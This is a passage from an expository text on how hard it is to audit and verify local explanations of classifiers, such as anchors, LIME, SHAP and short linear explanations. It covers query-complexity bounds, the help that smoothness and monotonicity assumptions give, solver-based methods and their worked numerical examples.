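People affected by a classifier usually cannot query it freely. Rejected job applicants, for example, might instead pool their applications, the decisions and the explanations they received, and check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg calculate how many cases such a group would need.

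"Auditing Local Explanations is Hard" defines a local explanation as a region around the instance and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the real one there. An anchor fits this definition because its region is the set of inputs that meet the rule, and its classifier always gives the same answer. An auditor tries to estimate how many explanations disagree with the real classifier on more than a chosen share, γ, of the cases in their region.

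An auditor can test an explanation only against other cases in the same region. The number of cases needed therefore depends on locality, λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give an auditing procedure that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the tolerance on γ and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations.

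With a small table of data, this may be feasible. The average anchor for boosted trees on the re-arrest data applied to 4.8% of test cases, so about 48 of every 1,000 records would be available to test it. With many features, the regions can become too small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier puts the middle sphere in one category and the inner and outer spheres in the other. A linear explanation that covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of the inputs in that ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that limit is about one input in 69 trillion.

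These results do not apply to someone who can choose the queries, because that person can create as many inputs inside a region as they like. They also do not cover SHAP, whose contributions do not come with a region or a simple classifier to test. The lower bound is a worst-case result, meaning that every auditing procedure fails at least a third of the time on some classifier and some set of explanations.

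A company that controls both the classifier and the explanations may want its decisions to look fairer than they are, and it can build the classifier so that LIME and SHAP misdescribe it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that where people do not trust the provider, an independent auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data. Passing the kind of audit they analyse would show only that the explanations match the decisions within their regions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

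### What assumptions about the classifier add

Knowing something about the classifier can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to prove a rule. Suppose the developer of the earlier filter, which checks for "prize" and 30 other words, guarantees that adding a word never turns a flagged message into an unflagged one. A single query can then prove the rule "prize is present". If the filter flags the message that contains "prize" and none of the other words, it must also flag the other billion or so messages that the rule covers.

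A limit on the classifier's complexity also helps. Suppose the filter is a decision tree that checks at most ten words in any message. If the rule has an exception, every covered message that reaches the same leaf is also an exception, so exceptions make up at least 1 in 1,024 of the messages the rule covers. The chance that 10,000 random queries would all miss them is about 1 in 17,500. Without the limit on depth, the same 10,000 answers would be consistent with 320,000 exceptions.

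For numerical features, the most useful assumption is smoothness, a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose a medical classifier gives a 50-year-old patient a probability of 0.93, and its output cannot change by more than 0.02 per year of age. If the patient's other features stay the same, the probability must remain above 0.5 at every age from 29 to 71, so one query determines the predicted class for infinitely many inputs.

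Bilodeau and colleagues used smoothness to show that direct queries can succeed where SHAP may not. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, their procedure tries random nearby values and looks for a large enough change. With n queries, the probability of detecting a sensitive feature is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the largest change in the feature, and L is the maximum slope. The procedure never reports a feature as sensitive when the output does not depend on it. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a detection rate of 92%.

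If several features can change together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, need roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. At the same rate of growth, 20 features would need about 200 million. The impossibility theorem also holds for smooth models, however, so smoothness does not help SHAP.

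Queries alone cannot establish any of these assumptions. A finite set of answers that fits a smooth function also fits one with a narrow spike between two of the queried inputs. The justification for them has to come from how the developer built the classifier or from examining its parts.

Some guarantees need no assumption about the classifier's design but hold only for most instances. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) starts from a decision tree that copies the classifier, as TREPAN's does. According to Koriche and colleagues, the paper shows that if the tree has high fidelity over all inputs, weighted equally, the conditions along its branches give high-precision rules for most instances. A program can learn such a tree efficiently if a few feature values are usually enough to determine the prediction. In the two-word filter, the average is 1.25 values, because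 each of the three flagged messages needs one and the empty message needs two. But a user cannot be sure that the rule for a particular instance is precise.

### The cost of looking inside

A solver with access to the classifier's parts can find sufficient conditions directly. The method of Ignatiev and colleagues starts with all of the instance's feature values and goes through them one at a time, dropping a value if the solver proves that the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. For the message (1,1), it can drop "prize" because "wire" alone guarantees a flag, but it must then keep "wire". If it tried to drop "wire" first, it would keep "prize" instead, so the user sees only one of the two conditions, as with Anchors.

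In tests on boosted trees, correcting a faulty explanation from LIME or Anchors took an average of 0.12 to 8.26 seconds, depending on the data set. Finding the shortest correct explanation took 63 seconds on the German credit data. Ignatiev reported in 2020 that the approach could handle boosted trees of practical size but only modest neural networks. One of the binarized networks in the counting study had about 25 neurons per layer, yet the formula encoding it had roughly 202,000 clauses.

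Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Koriche and colleagues list results showing that deciding whether a rule of a given length reaches a given precision is NP-hard, even for a single decision tree. The problem is harder still for neural networks, because it requires both searching over possible rules and counting the exceptions to each. Exact methods also need a separate translation for each type of classifier, so they lose the main advantage of a model-agnostic system.

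### A bound for short linear explanations

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, by Koriche and colleagues, gives a guarantee that requires only queries and applies to every instance. Its explanations are weighted sums, like LIME's, but each sum must equal the classifier's output at the instance and have at most k non-zero coefficients, including the intercept.

The guarantee concerns inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from the instance because they give the same weighted sum. The relevance error measures how much the classifier's outputs for these inputs differ from its output for the instance. If the classifier returns only categories, it is the share of these inputs that get a different prediction. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the classifier over the whole neighbourhood, divided by four because outputs run from −1 to 1. Koriche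 and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

Here the probability of drawing an input shrinks by a factor of e^(−σ) for each feature that differs from the instance, so a larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood. The proof uses the fact that inputs matching the instance on all k features make up at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ of the neighbourhood, and the explanation cannot distinguish them from the instance. If the classifier often gave these inputs different outputs, the explanation would be wrong about many of them, which would raise the fidelity error.

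For the two-word filter, 1 means that a message is flagged or a word is present, and −1 means the opposite. At σ = 1, the best explanation using only an intercept and "prize" for the message (1,1) is 0.73 + 0.27 × "prize". Its fidelity error is 0.053 and the multiplier is 1.87, so the bound guarantees a relevance error of at most 9.9%. The true relevance error is 0 because the filter flags every message that contains "prize".

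The bound is most useful for short explanations and small neighbourhoods. With k = 5, the multiplier is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A fidelity error of 0.25 would give a bound of 1.2 at σ = 1, which is uninformative because the relevance error cannot exceed 1.

Finding the explanation with the lowest fidelity error is hard. Koriche and colleagues solve the problem exactly for small and medium data sets and offer a faster approximate method for larger ones. The faster method's guarantee includes an extra factor of 1 + 81k·cosh²(σ/2), which is about 965 for k = 5 and σ = 2. At those settings, the guarantee is informative only when the best possible fidelity error is below about 0.05%, although the method did far better in their experiments than it guarantees.

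The result does not extend to LIME, whose surrogate can differ from the classifier at the instance itself. In tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their methods because its surrogate did not have to match the original prediction, but its relevance error was consistently higher. Kernel SHAP does match the prediction, but it generally gives every feature a contribution, and keeping only the few largest contributions would break the match.

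Even when an explanation meets both conditions, the bound limits only an average over the chosen neighbourhood. Users must also estimate the fidelity error from a sample, and that estimate has a small probability of being too low. A relevance error of 2% would mean that one in 50 of the inputs that are indistinguishable from the instance under the explanation gets a different prediction.
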